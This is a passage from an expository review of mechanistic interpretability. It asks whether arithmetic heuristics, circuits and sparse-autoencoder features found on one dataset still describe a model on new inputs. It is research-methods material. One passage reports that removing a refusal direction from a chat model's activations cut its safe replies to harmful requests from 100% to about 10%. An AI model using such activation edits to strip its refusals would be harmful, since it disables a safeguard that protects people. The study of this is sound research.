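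2. The other path looks only at the last digits. One of the features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and it favours answers ending in 5.

The model answers 95 because it is the number ending in 5 closest to the rough estimate of 92.

If this account is right, failures in the two paths should produce different mistakes. The estimate can be wrong by nearly 5 without affecting the answer. But if it came out as 89, the model would answer 85 instead of 95, because 85 is closer, and would be wrong by exactly ten. If the last-digit path failed instead, the answer would be about the right size but end in the wrong digit. In a study of Llama 3 8B's mistakes when adding several numbers, the wrong answers tended to share most of their digits with the right one but were not close to it in value. We would expect this from a model that handles digits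 separately, although Llama is a different model from Claude.

The last-digit path should extend to larger numbers better than the rough-size path. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so 100 narrow rules, one for each pair, would give the right last digit for whole numbers of any length. But a network that estimates sums near 90 well may estimate sums near 9,000 badly. There may also be other paths, since Anthropic cautioned that its method shows only part of what happens inside the model.

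At least some narrow rules respond to the numbers in an arithmetic problem and not to how the problem is written, which is the sort of stability a forecaster needs when the price task changes its currency sign. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied Nikankin and colleagues' classification to three small Llama models, giving them arithmetic problems as symbols, as code and in words. Neurons in the circuit shared by all three forms mostly kept the same type of heuristic. Agreement was lower for the exact rule, and lower for division than for the other operations.

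### Board games and street maps

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They worked out the state of the board from the model's activations, and when they changed the activations that stood for a disc, the predicted moves changed to match. Many people took this as evidence that the network had learned a model of the board. But as Nikankin and colleagues note, another group showed in 2024 that this kind of network predicts legal moves by using many heuristics.

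These two findings are compatible, and the heuristics could still be reliable. In Othello, a move is legal if, in some direction, a line of opposing discs runs from the empty square to one of the player's own. Counting every square, direction and length of line that fits on the board gives 1,036 such patterns. A network with one correct rule for each would classify every possible position correctly, including positions that have never occurred in a game. It would first have to work out the discs' colours from the list of moves, which is harder and could fail on unusual games. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics would suffice for legal moves, but think no heuristic for arithmetic is likely to generalise to all possible results.

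Research on navigation shows what can happen when the coverage is incomplete. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always suggested legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these turns contained streets that don't exist. When forced to take detours, the networks often failed to find a valid route. A 2025 follow-up trained a network on the orbits of planets. The network predicted the orbits well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces between the bodies, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

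Both studies relied on the networks' outputs and did not examine their internals. The detour test revealed a failure that ordinary accuracy hides, and the researchers did not need to analyse a circuit to devise it. The results show that the networks do not behave as though they had one correct map, but without evidence from the internals, they don't establish that the networks contain a bag of heuristics. A single procedure using a badly distorted map could also produce this behaviour.

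### Whether a bag is unpredictable

A network that relies on heuristics can still be predictable on new inputs. The Othello patterns and the last-digit table show that a large enough set of narrow rules can cover everything. Even when the rules leave gaps, knowing them can help to find the gaps. For example, a neuron that is active only for answers from 150 to 180 will not help with 181. A researcher with a full list of rules could look for sums that few rules cover and expect the model to do worse on them.

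Nikankin and colleagues found that counting the heuristic neurons that should apply to a sum did not predict whether Llama 3 8B would get it right. They compared 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong, and the wrong sums had more of these neurons on average. When they added up how strongly the neurons had actually pushed towards the right answer, the correct sums had only a slight advantage. The model had enough rules for the sums it got wrong, but the neurons did not respond strongly enough or did not favour the right answer enough. The test is small, but it suggests that knowing which inputs trigger each neuron is a poor guide to errors unless you also know how strongly the neuron responds.

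The rules also interact. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers in a sum often pass information to later neurons instead of voting for an answer directly, so removing or weakening one of these rules can change when others become active. If the rules only added votes at the end, you could compute the total votes for any sum by adding 3,200 numbers. Because they interact, you have to follow the effects through the layers, and a complete account of those effects gets close to running the network.

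A researcher can run the network on every arithmetic problem with both numbers between 0 and 300, since there are only 90,601 for each operation. Nobody can do that for questions in ordinary language, so a forecaster would have to reason about which rules might become active together on inputs that nobody has written yet. With 3,200 rules, there are far too many combinations to check. A single algorithm with a few variables would be much easier to reason about, provided that the network computes those variables on the new inputs.

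The helix formula and the heuristic rules both describe how a model chooses a single token. Llama 3 8B writes numbers up to about 1,000 as one token, but it needs more than one for larger answers, such as 1,360 for 640 + 720. Neither explanation predicts the model's answer to that sum without further assumptions about how the model splits it into tokens.

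## Whether a circuit found on one set of inputs describes others

The arithmetic studies mostly tested their explanations on the same range of numbers they had used to find them. A stricter test is to find an explanation on one set of inputs and measure how well it matches the network on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using a task where they controlled exactly how the new inputs differed from the old ones.

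### Simplified models of bracket matching

The task was to close brackets. In a string such as ([]){}, each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings and then tested them on three kinds of new string:

- **Familiar structures** have the same pattern of opening and closing as some training string, but with other bracket types. If ([]) was in the training data, {()} has a familiar structure.
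- **New structures** have patterns that never occurred in training, with no deeper nesting.
- **Deeper strings** have up to twenty levels of nesting.

The networks were 100% accurate on familiar structures, nearly 100% on new ones and about 75% on more deeply nested strings. They seemed to use a sensible method in which the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second looks back for the most recent open bracket at the current depth.

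Friedman and colleagues concentrated on the second layer's attention head. Each position in the string produces a list of numbers called a query, and the head takes most of its information from the earlier positions whose own lists, called keys, match that query best. They simplified this step in three ways:

1. In projection, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the few directions in which these varied most, and discarded the rest.
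2. In clustering, they sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its group.
3. In one-hot attention, the head reads only the best-matching position instead of spreading its attention over several. This simplification uses no data.

Researchers often use projection to visualise what an attention head is doing. Friedman and colleagues ran each simplified network and compared its predictions with the original's. With only four dimensions left, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar structures. On new structures it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. Networks simplified by clustering had the same problem. Anyone who forecast from these simplified versions would have expected the original network to generalise worse than it did.

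The discarded directions were small but important. The strongest directions seem to record little more than whether a depth is odd or even, since the mistaken heads tended to attend two levels too high or too low. Parity is often enough to find the right bracket in a familiar string. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled.

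One-hot attention was wrong in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper strings. Predictions based on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy on those strings, and its good match on new structures did not reveal this error.

They repeated the projection experiment on four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java functions. The simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. They suggest that in code written by people, other clues usually reveal the type of bracket. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. For one head that seems to do this copying, the match was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the new languages.

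Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough, because a feature can matter for new inputs and still account for little of the variation in the activations. They compare this to research on the retina, where some cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. Researchers who showed the eye only simple bars and grids could not have discovered what those cells do.

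The models are tiny, and the experiments simplify only one part at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might do more damage.

### Failures on ordinary inputs

A circuit can also fail on inputs of the same kind. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Niels uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts on which three published circuits did worst. One circuit is for the "John and Mary" sentence, one completes a range of years with a later year, and one names the next parameter in a Python function's description.

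For each test they ran the model on one prompt and patched every connection outside the circuit from a second, replacement prompt. They measured the damage with the KL divergence,

D = Σ_w M(w) · log(M(w) / C(w))

where M(w) and C(w) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to word w. It is zero if they agree exactly. It is large if the circuit gives a low probability to words that the model thinks likely. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts for each task:

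| KL divergence | Names | Years | Python parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| Worst pair found | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

The circuit that handles years was the most reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. As one could have guessed, those cases came from prompts with a late starting year, such as 94, and a replacement with a very early one, such as 01.

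The failures of the names circuit were less predictable. Many of the worst involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The suspected cause is that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant on most prompts but become active on these, like the second unit in the toy network. The dataset contains only eight objects, so others might produce worse failures. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases had the same replacement prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to answer "file" although the word wasn't in the original prompt.

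The averages look bad as well. Assuming natural logarithms, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave a word a probability of about 0.6% if the model were certain of that word. But this test is harsher than the one researchers used to find the names circuit. Their replacement prompts changed only the names, while here the object and the place could change too.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to apparently minor changes in the ablation, and concluded that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. If activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from a prompt with the same place and object, they still carry correct information about both, and the circuit only has to supply the names. If the names, place and object all differ,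 the circuit has to supply all three. A circuit that scores 90% could therefore be either a fairly complete explanation or a small piece of one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the names circuit, already showed that a faithfulness score can fail to reveal missing parts of a circuit. A cut-down version without the backup heads involved in self-repair was about as faithful as the full circuit. Disabling the same heads in both the cut-down circuit and the whole model revealed the omission, because the whole model performed much better.

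Testing a circuit on more prompts helps only with prompts of the same kind. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent tests are enough to be 95% sure that the 99.5th percentile in the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. But this holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. They ask what would happen if Mary were secretly planning to give somebody an atomic bomb, which prompts about ordinary gifts can't answer.

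### Searching again with different data

These results are from 2024 or earlier, on models that were already old or very small. Researchers have since studied how much a circuit changes when they repeat the search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) score a connection's importance by how much the output changes when they patch that connection from a corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact scores across prompts was often about half the mean. With a popular approximation that estimates the scores from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. A circuit search averages these scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring connections, so small changes in the data can easily push borderline connections in or out.

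They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each, for three tasks and three models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared about 72.

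Surprisingly, circuits from newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) overlapped more, which suggests that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because one of the tasks, subject-verb agreement, had no paraphrases. On that task, the outputs of the circuits found in the instruction-trained Llama model differed from the model's own on about three quarters of the prompts.

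Changing the search settings had a larger effect. For the task with years, two settings of the same method gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections and an overlap of 0.086, although each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. Their different sizes explain some of this, since a circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.36 with one of 28. On the names task, circuits from seven different settings had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so some of the reported instability comes from comparing circuits that describe the model badly.

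Méloux and colleagues say this instability could come from small samples or poor approximations, so it does not prove that no unique circuit exists. They also note that their measure counts every connection equally, which could hide a stable core with changing connections around it.

### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

How stable a circuit looks also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers with circuits made of individual neurons. The comparison covers five models with roughly two to four billion parameters, and six tasks, including addition, the names task and science questions.

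For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consists of the parts that they selected in at least half of the examples. They measured two properties:

- Reuse is the share of an example's own circuit that the task's circuit covers.
- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy on a task from removing its own circuit, minus the average loss on the same task from removing each of the other tasks' circuits.

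If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 40 on average, the gap is 20 points. Every experiment was run with two methods of scoring importance, one based on gradients and the other on a related technique called relevance patching.

| | Median reuse, gradients | Median reuse, relevance | Specificity gap, gradients | Specificity gap, relevance |
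|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit does about as much damage as removing the task's own, apparently because the circuits share many feed-forward layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. A network can hardly do anything without those layers, so it isn't surprising that the circuits share them. Knowing that they will also matter on a new input doesn't help much in predicting the output.

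Neuron circuits are more informative about the task, but mostly different neurons matter from one example to the next. This would be expected if each neuron follows a narrow rule, as in a bag of heuristics, but it could also be noise in the scores. For the same task, the component circuits found by the two scoring methods had an overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the gradient method, had an average overlap of 0.56. In this experiment, the choice of method affected a component circuit more than the choice of task did.

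Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the addition circuit and not in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. They also tested features from sparse autoencoders in one model, Gemma 2 2B, and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Different connections, same computation

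*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found many valid circuits in tiny networks, but its counts don't measure how often those circuits would disagree on new inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language models by changing the words in a task while keeping the rule the same. Each prompt has six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the sixth.

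They chose words from four frequency bands in the models' training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They drew three separate samples for each condition and used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The search goes through the connections and removes each one if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold.

In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of only 0.366, but circuits from two samples of the same band had an overlap of just 0.385. Since the search found a different circuit nearly every time, even within a band, the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

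The extra connections weren't specialised either. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where they had found the extra connections, and by 0.733 on the others. The connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common connections and the full circuits in every model except the smallest.

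The larger core comes from comparing several bands, so it was not a prediction about a band nobody had studied. Circuits from single bands did worse than the core. In the largest model, circuits found on the two more common bands got only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right, although every model above the smallest got at least 92.9% right in each band. Circuits found on rarer words got 92.1% right on common ones, which Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits again differed in structure and transferred well, but the direction that transferred better was reversed in four of the five models.

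To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A symbol at the start of the prompt determines whether the network should copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a table learned in training. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained networks used different parts for the two rules. In all six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Insensitive tests alone therefore don't explain the good transfer between word bands.

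### Why the measurements disagree

A network often has redundant routes. Suppose routes A and B carry the same information to the output, and either would be enough. If a circuit search tries removing A first, the output doesn't change, so the search deletes A and then has to keep B. If it starts with B, it keeps A. The two circuits give the same answers but share no connections in this part of the network. Small differences in the prompts can change which route the search tries to remove first, or which one falls below the threshold for keeping it.

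The two circuits agree only where both routes carry the information. If an input disrupts only one route, the circuit that includes that route will wrongly predict a failure, as would a causal model that leaves out a backup head. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the frequency of the words, which is a mild shift, and kept the rule and the layout of the prompts the same. Their result is therefore good evidence that a difference in structure alone doesn't mean the computations differ, but weaker evidence that the circuits would agree on really new kinds of input.

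The scoring method can also hide differences. Suppose a task needs head H to send its output to two later parts, P and Q, but a circuit includes only the connection from H to P. Scoring by component keeps everything H sends out, including the connection to Q, so the circuit looks complete, whereas scoring by connection cuts the connection to Q and the circuit fails. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions were about 12% accurate when scored by connection and about 97% accurate when scored by component.

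Passing the stricter test doesn't show what information a circuit's connections carry. Friedman and colleagues also studied copying, in their code models, and found that a few dimensions captured the copying head much worse in unfamiliar languages. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead passed each connection's full activations through unchanged. The same head may well do the copying on every kind of input while a short description of how it does so holds on only some. A forecaster needs the short description to reason about the head without running it.

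### Certified circuits

One response to this instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive changes in the data. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any existing search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often the search selects each part.
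4. Include a part if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if the search rejects it in more than a share τ. Abstain on the others, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude parts would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

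The brackets mean rounding down. Their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed example. Their largest reported guarantee covers 59 changes. With the same τ, that would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only for large datasets.

The guarantee covers which parts belong to the circuit, not whether the circuit matches the network on new inputs, so Anani and colleagues tested that separately. On a shifted version of the years task in GPT-2 small, a certified circuit with 0.8% of the connections got every answer right, while a circuit found by ordinary search needed 4%.

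Their most dramatic results are for images, and these are harder to interpret. They found a circuit for each class of image in a standard dataset and tested it on a much harder set of photographs of the same class. The full network got 7% of these right, the ordinary circuits 60% and the certified circuits 94%, with each type of circuit measured at its best-scoring size. Each circuit had only to recognise its own class, which is easier once the parts that favour other classes are removed. Such circuits might be useful as detectors for a single class. But if the certified circuits are right 94% of the time and the network 7%, the two can agree on at most about 13% of the photographs. The certified circuits therefore predict the network's behaviour worse than the ordinary ones do, and they overestimate its accuracy, as one-hot attention did on deep brackets.

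A different kind of certificate, which Anani and colleagues attribute to Hadad and colleagues (2026), covers the inputs instead of the dataset, guaranteeing that a fixed circuit stays faithful when an input changes slightly. This is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it relies on exact verification, which so far works only for small models on simple image datasets.

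## Whether learned features depend on the data used to find them

A circuit search usually uses a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, so its results naturally depend on them. Sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries that many researchers use to describe what a network represents, learn from hundreds of millions of tokens. With that much data, a dictionary might list the network's own features, and researchers could then train it once and use it on any input. Whether they can depends on how training determines which features the dictionary includes.

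### How training fills a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one point in a network, a list of numbers x, and rewrites them in two steps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give the usual form:

a = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It computes a score for every feature in the dictionary and applies relu, so a_i is how strongly feature i is active. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the activations. The result, x̂, is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the W matrices and the b terms to make this loss small:

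loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that only a few features are active at a time. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Another common design, Top-K, has no penalty and keeps only the k highest scores for each token.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Activations of 3 and 4 reconstruct x exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. A single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would also reconstruct x exactly, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Adding this feature is worthwhile only if vectors like (3, 4) are common in the training data. The loss doesn't measure whether the network uses that combination.

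A dictionary has a fixed number of places, so adding one feature usually means leaving out another. Suppose a concept adds s to the activations along its own direction, which has length one and is perpendicular to the other directions. Without a feature for it, the error on each token where it occurs is s². With a feature, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest when a = s − λ/2. The feature then saves (s − λ/2)² on each of those tokens. With λ = 2, the savings might be:

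| Pattern | Strength s | Saving where it occurs | How often it occurs | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but rare concept | 10 | 81 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000081 |
| Faint but common pattern | 2 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Same strong concept, different data | 10 | 81 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0081 |

In the first dataset, a feature for the faint pattern reduces the training loss about twelve times as much as one for the strong concept, so it is the better one to learn when the number of features is limited. In data where the strong concept is a hundred times more common, a feature for the strong concept reduces the loss about eight times as much as one for the faint pattern. Rare concepts can go unlearned even when there are many examples of them, since a concept that occurs once in a million tokens still occurs 400 times in 400 million. Training doesn't calculate these reductions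 explicitly, but it changes the weights a little after each batch of tokens, and a rare concept affects few batches.

### Web text and chat logs

A 2024 experiment tested this on refusal. The researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model trained to follow instructions. One learned from 400 million tokens of web text and the other from 400 million tokens of people's conversations with chatbots. Everything else was the same, and the researchers even wrapped the web text in the model's chat format. They then tested both dictionaries on both kinds of text:

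| Dictionary trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained | Rise in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicts the next token when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text, but the variance explained differed by only about six or seven points. The web dictionary seems to describe the same things slightly less well, though these averages come from only 20 passages for each kind of text.

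The difference was much larger for refusal. To find the refusal direction, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then took the few features whose average activity differed most between the two sets and fitted a weighted sum of them to the refusal direction. The web dictionary needed more than 32 features to approximate this direction more closely than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

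The researchers also read the texts that most activated the top features. In the chat dictionary, the two features most associated with harmful instructions were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web dictionary, one of the top two was often active at the end of the model's answers, and the other on line breaks in texts about chemistry. The web dictionary feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, and was active on words such as "bomb". Someone who used it to predict refusals would probably expect the model to refuse a history question about a bombing. The researchers warn that they checked these interpretations only briefly.

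The chat-log dictionary might have done better because chat text brings out what the model learned from its chat training. To test this, the researchers used the same two datasets to train two more dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. The base model's chat-log dictionary reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's web-text dictionary did. The choice of data therefore mattered more than the choice of model version.

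The experiment used one small model and one dictionary for each combination, so some of the differences could be chance. But the result fits the arithmetic above, because harmful instructions are rare in web text. It also means that a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it. Someone with only the web dictionary might have concluded that the model has no simple representation of refusal.

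### Different seeds

Two dictionaries trained on the same model and data can learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several dictionary designs. Dictionaries with the activity penalty were more stable across seeds than Top-K ones, even at the same level of sparsity.

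Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, pair the features of two dictionaries one to one, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They count a feature as shared if its direction and its partner's have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, meaning an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Two dictionaries trained on web text shared 54% of their features for GPT-2 small but 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. These dictionaries were trained on 100 to 150 million tokens, so longer training might have raised the overlap.

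A feature found in only one dictionary is not necessarily spurious. If a network uses far more features than a dictionary can hold, two dictionaries could each contain a different but correct selection. They could also divide the same activations differently, which is the identifiability problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* concludes that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations but not an exhaustive list of the features the model uses. A forecaster who reasons from a feature should at least check whether it reappears when the dictionary is trained with another seed.

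### Features in new domains

Researchers often choose a feature from a dictionary by finding the one that best separates two sets of examples. That feature can fail on new inputs, whether or not the dictionary contains a better one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this on answerability (whether a question can be answered from the information given). They used published dictionaries of 131,000 features for an instruction-trained Gemma 2 model.

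They chose the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a standard set of passages with questions. The best were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions. A linear probe trained directly on the activations reached about 90%. Heindrich and colleagues then tried both on four other datasets:

- In similar questions about short passages, a few of the best features matched the probe.
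- In equations with a missing variable, such as "n × t" when the prompt gives n and u, several features and the probe did well.
- In questions about the age of a named person, who was either famous or unknown, a few features did fairly well but the probe did badly.
- In yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.

In an earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for the equations, the named people and the yes-or-no questions, but selecting features by their performance on SQuAD picked different ones. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. In these cases the problem was the choice of feature, so a larger set of examples from several domains might have helped. The probe's results were also uneven, so the failures don't show that dictionaries are worse than simpler tools.

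Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained some classifiers on features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B and others on the model's activations, then tested both on eight tasks whose inputs differed from the training data. They translated the text for three tasks, and altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three more. The other two tasks, judging grammar and logical implication, used deliberately harder examples. The classifiers trained on features often did worse than those trained on activations.

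One task was to recognise whether an English text contains the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that did this with a score of 0.99. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a text with the phrase above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. When they translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64. They then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and not active on the French one.

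The description "mentions of living rooms" was accurate for the English examples, but a forecaster relying on it would have wrongly expected the feature to be active on a French advertisement for a flat. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers failed because they relied on features that happened to go with the right answer in training. Removing the features that looked irrelevant recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the shift, so the main cause was probably that relevant features stopped working.

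Zhang and colleagues took an image model's activations on photographs of ten kinds of object and removed those for one kind, the tench (a fish), before training dictionaries on the rest. They then looked for the combination of features that best identified a tench, counting a photograph as a tench only if every feature in the combination was active. They scored each combination by F1, which is 1 when the combination picks out all the tench and nothing else.

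| Design | F1, tench in the training data | F1, tench held out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Activity penalty | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench in the data, a single Top-K feature was enough for the score of 0.98. Without tench, a combination of features learned from other objects could still pick out many of the fish. In the dictionary with the activity penalty, 94% of the photographs this combination selected were tench, but it found only 61% of all the tench photographs. The other nine objects were hardly affected. Tench are the easiest of the ten objects to separate from the rest, so a harder concept might well have done worse.

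Zhang and colleagues also tested whether features stay inactive on inputs unlike anything in the data. They generated artificial activations outside the range of the photographs and selected combinations of features to exclude them. The combinations excluded about 98% of the artificial points. Giving these points more weight in the selection increased the error on ordinary photographs, from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K. The artificial points lay in random directions, which are probably easier to exclude than unfamiliar photographs. A feature's inactivity on very unfamiliar inputs is therefore not much evidence that it is reliable on moderately unfamiliar ones.

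A description of a feature, like the feature itself, may not hold beyond the data used to find it. Zhang and colleagues looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on words starting with a given letter. For the letter b, a rule describing the feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. The feature was also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox".

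### What carries over

Much of a dictionary still works after the model or the data changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, using two billion tokens of web text for each. They then applied these dictionaries to the chat versions of the same models.

Switching from web text to chat text raised the dictionaries' unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The dictionaries were about 9% worse than ones trained on the chat models with chat text. Performance hardly fell on the Qwen models, perhaps because their base versions had already learned from a lot of conversation. As in the refusal experiment, changing the data had a larger effect than changing the model.

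Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. They ran the base and chat models on identical text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations differed most. The dictionaries still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well on these tokens, but largely with different features from those active in the base model. The overlap between the two models' active features was between 0.1 and 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets.

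The directions survive chat training, so the dictionary remains useful. But people describe a feature by the inputs that activate it, and chat training changes those inputs, so a description written for the base model may be wrong for the chat model.

Refusal was again harder to capture than the averages suggest. In Gemma 2 2B, the 64 features most associated with harmful instructions in the chat model gave a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the true refusal direction. When the features were chosen from the base model's activations, the similarity was 0.34, and the two sets shared only five features. Even so, when Galichin and colleagues removed the first direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, as it did with the true direction.

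Features can also carry over partially to concepts missing from the data used to find them. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses a dictionary to stop an image generator from producing a particular artistic style. The method finds the features most specific to that style and reverses them during generation. To test generalisation, Cywiński and Deja trained a dictionary on a random 25 of 50 styles and tried to remove each of the 50.

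| | Styles in the training data | Styles not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Images that no longer show the removed style | 99.8% | 51.0% |
| Images in other styles that a classifier still recognises | 99.2% | 67.4% |

Cywiński and Deja count this as effective generalisation. It is impressive that features learned from other styles work at all on a new one, but half the images still showed the unwanted style. The intervention also damaged about a third of the images in other styles, so the features it reversed were evidently not specific to the new style.

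### Better data and larger dictionaries

The simplest remedy is to train a dictionary on the kind of data where it will be used. In the refusal experiment, even a dictionary trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, was better for refusal than one trained on 400 million tokens of web text. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that adding synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data produced more features on that subject.

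This works only if researchers know in advance which domain matters, and forecasters often worry about inputs that nobody has thought of. Specialising also has a drawback, since the chat dictionary explained less of the variation in web text than the web dictionary did. The researchers who ran the refusal experiment had hoped to train one dictionary and reuse it for any task, but they now think this is much less likely to work. They suggest adapting existing dictionaries to new domains with a little extra training, or training extremely large ones on varied data.

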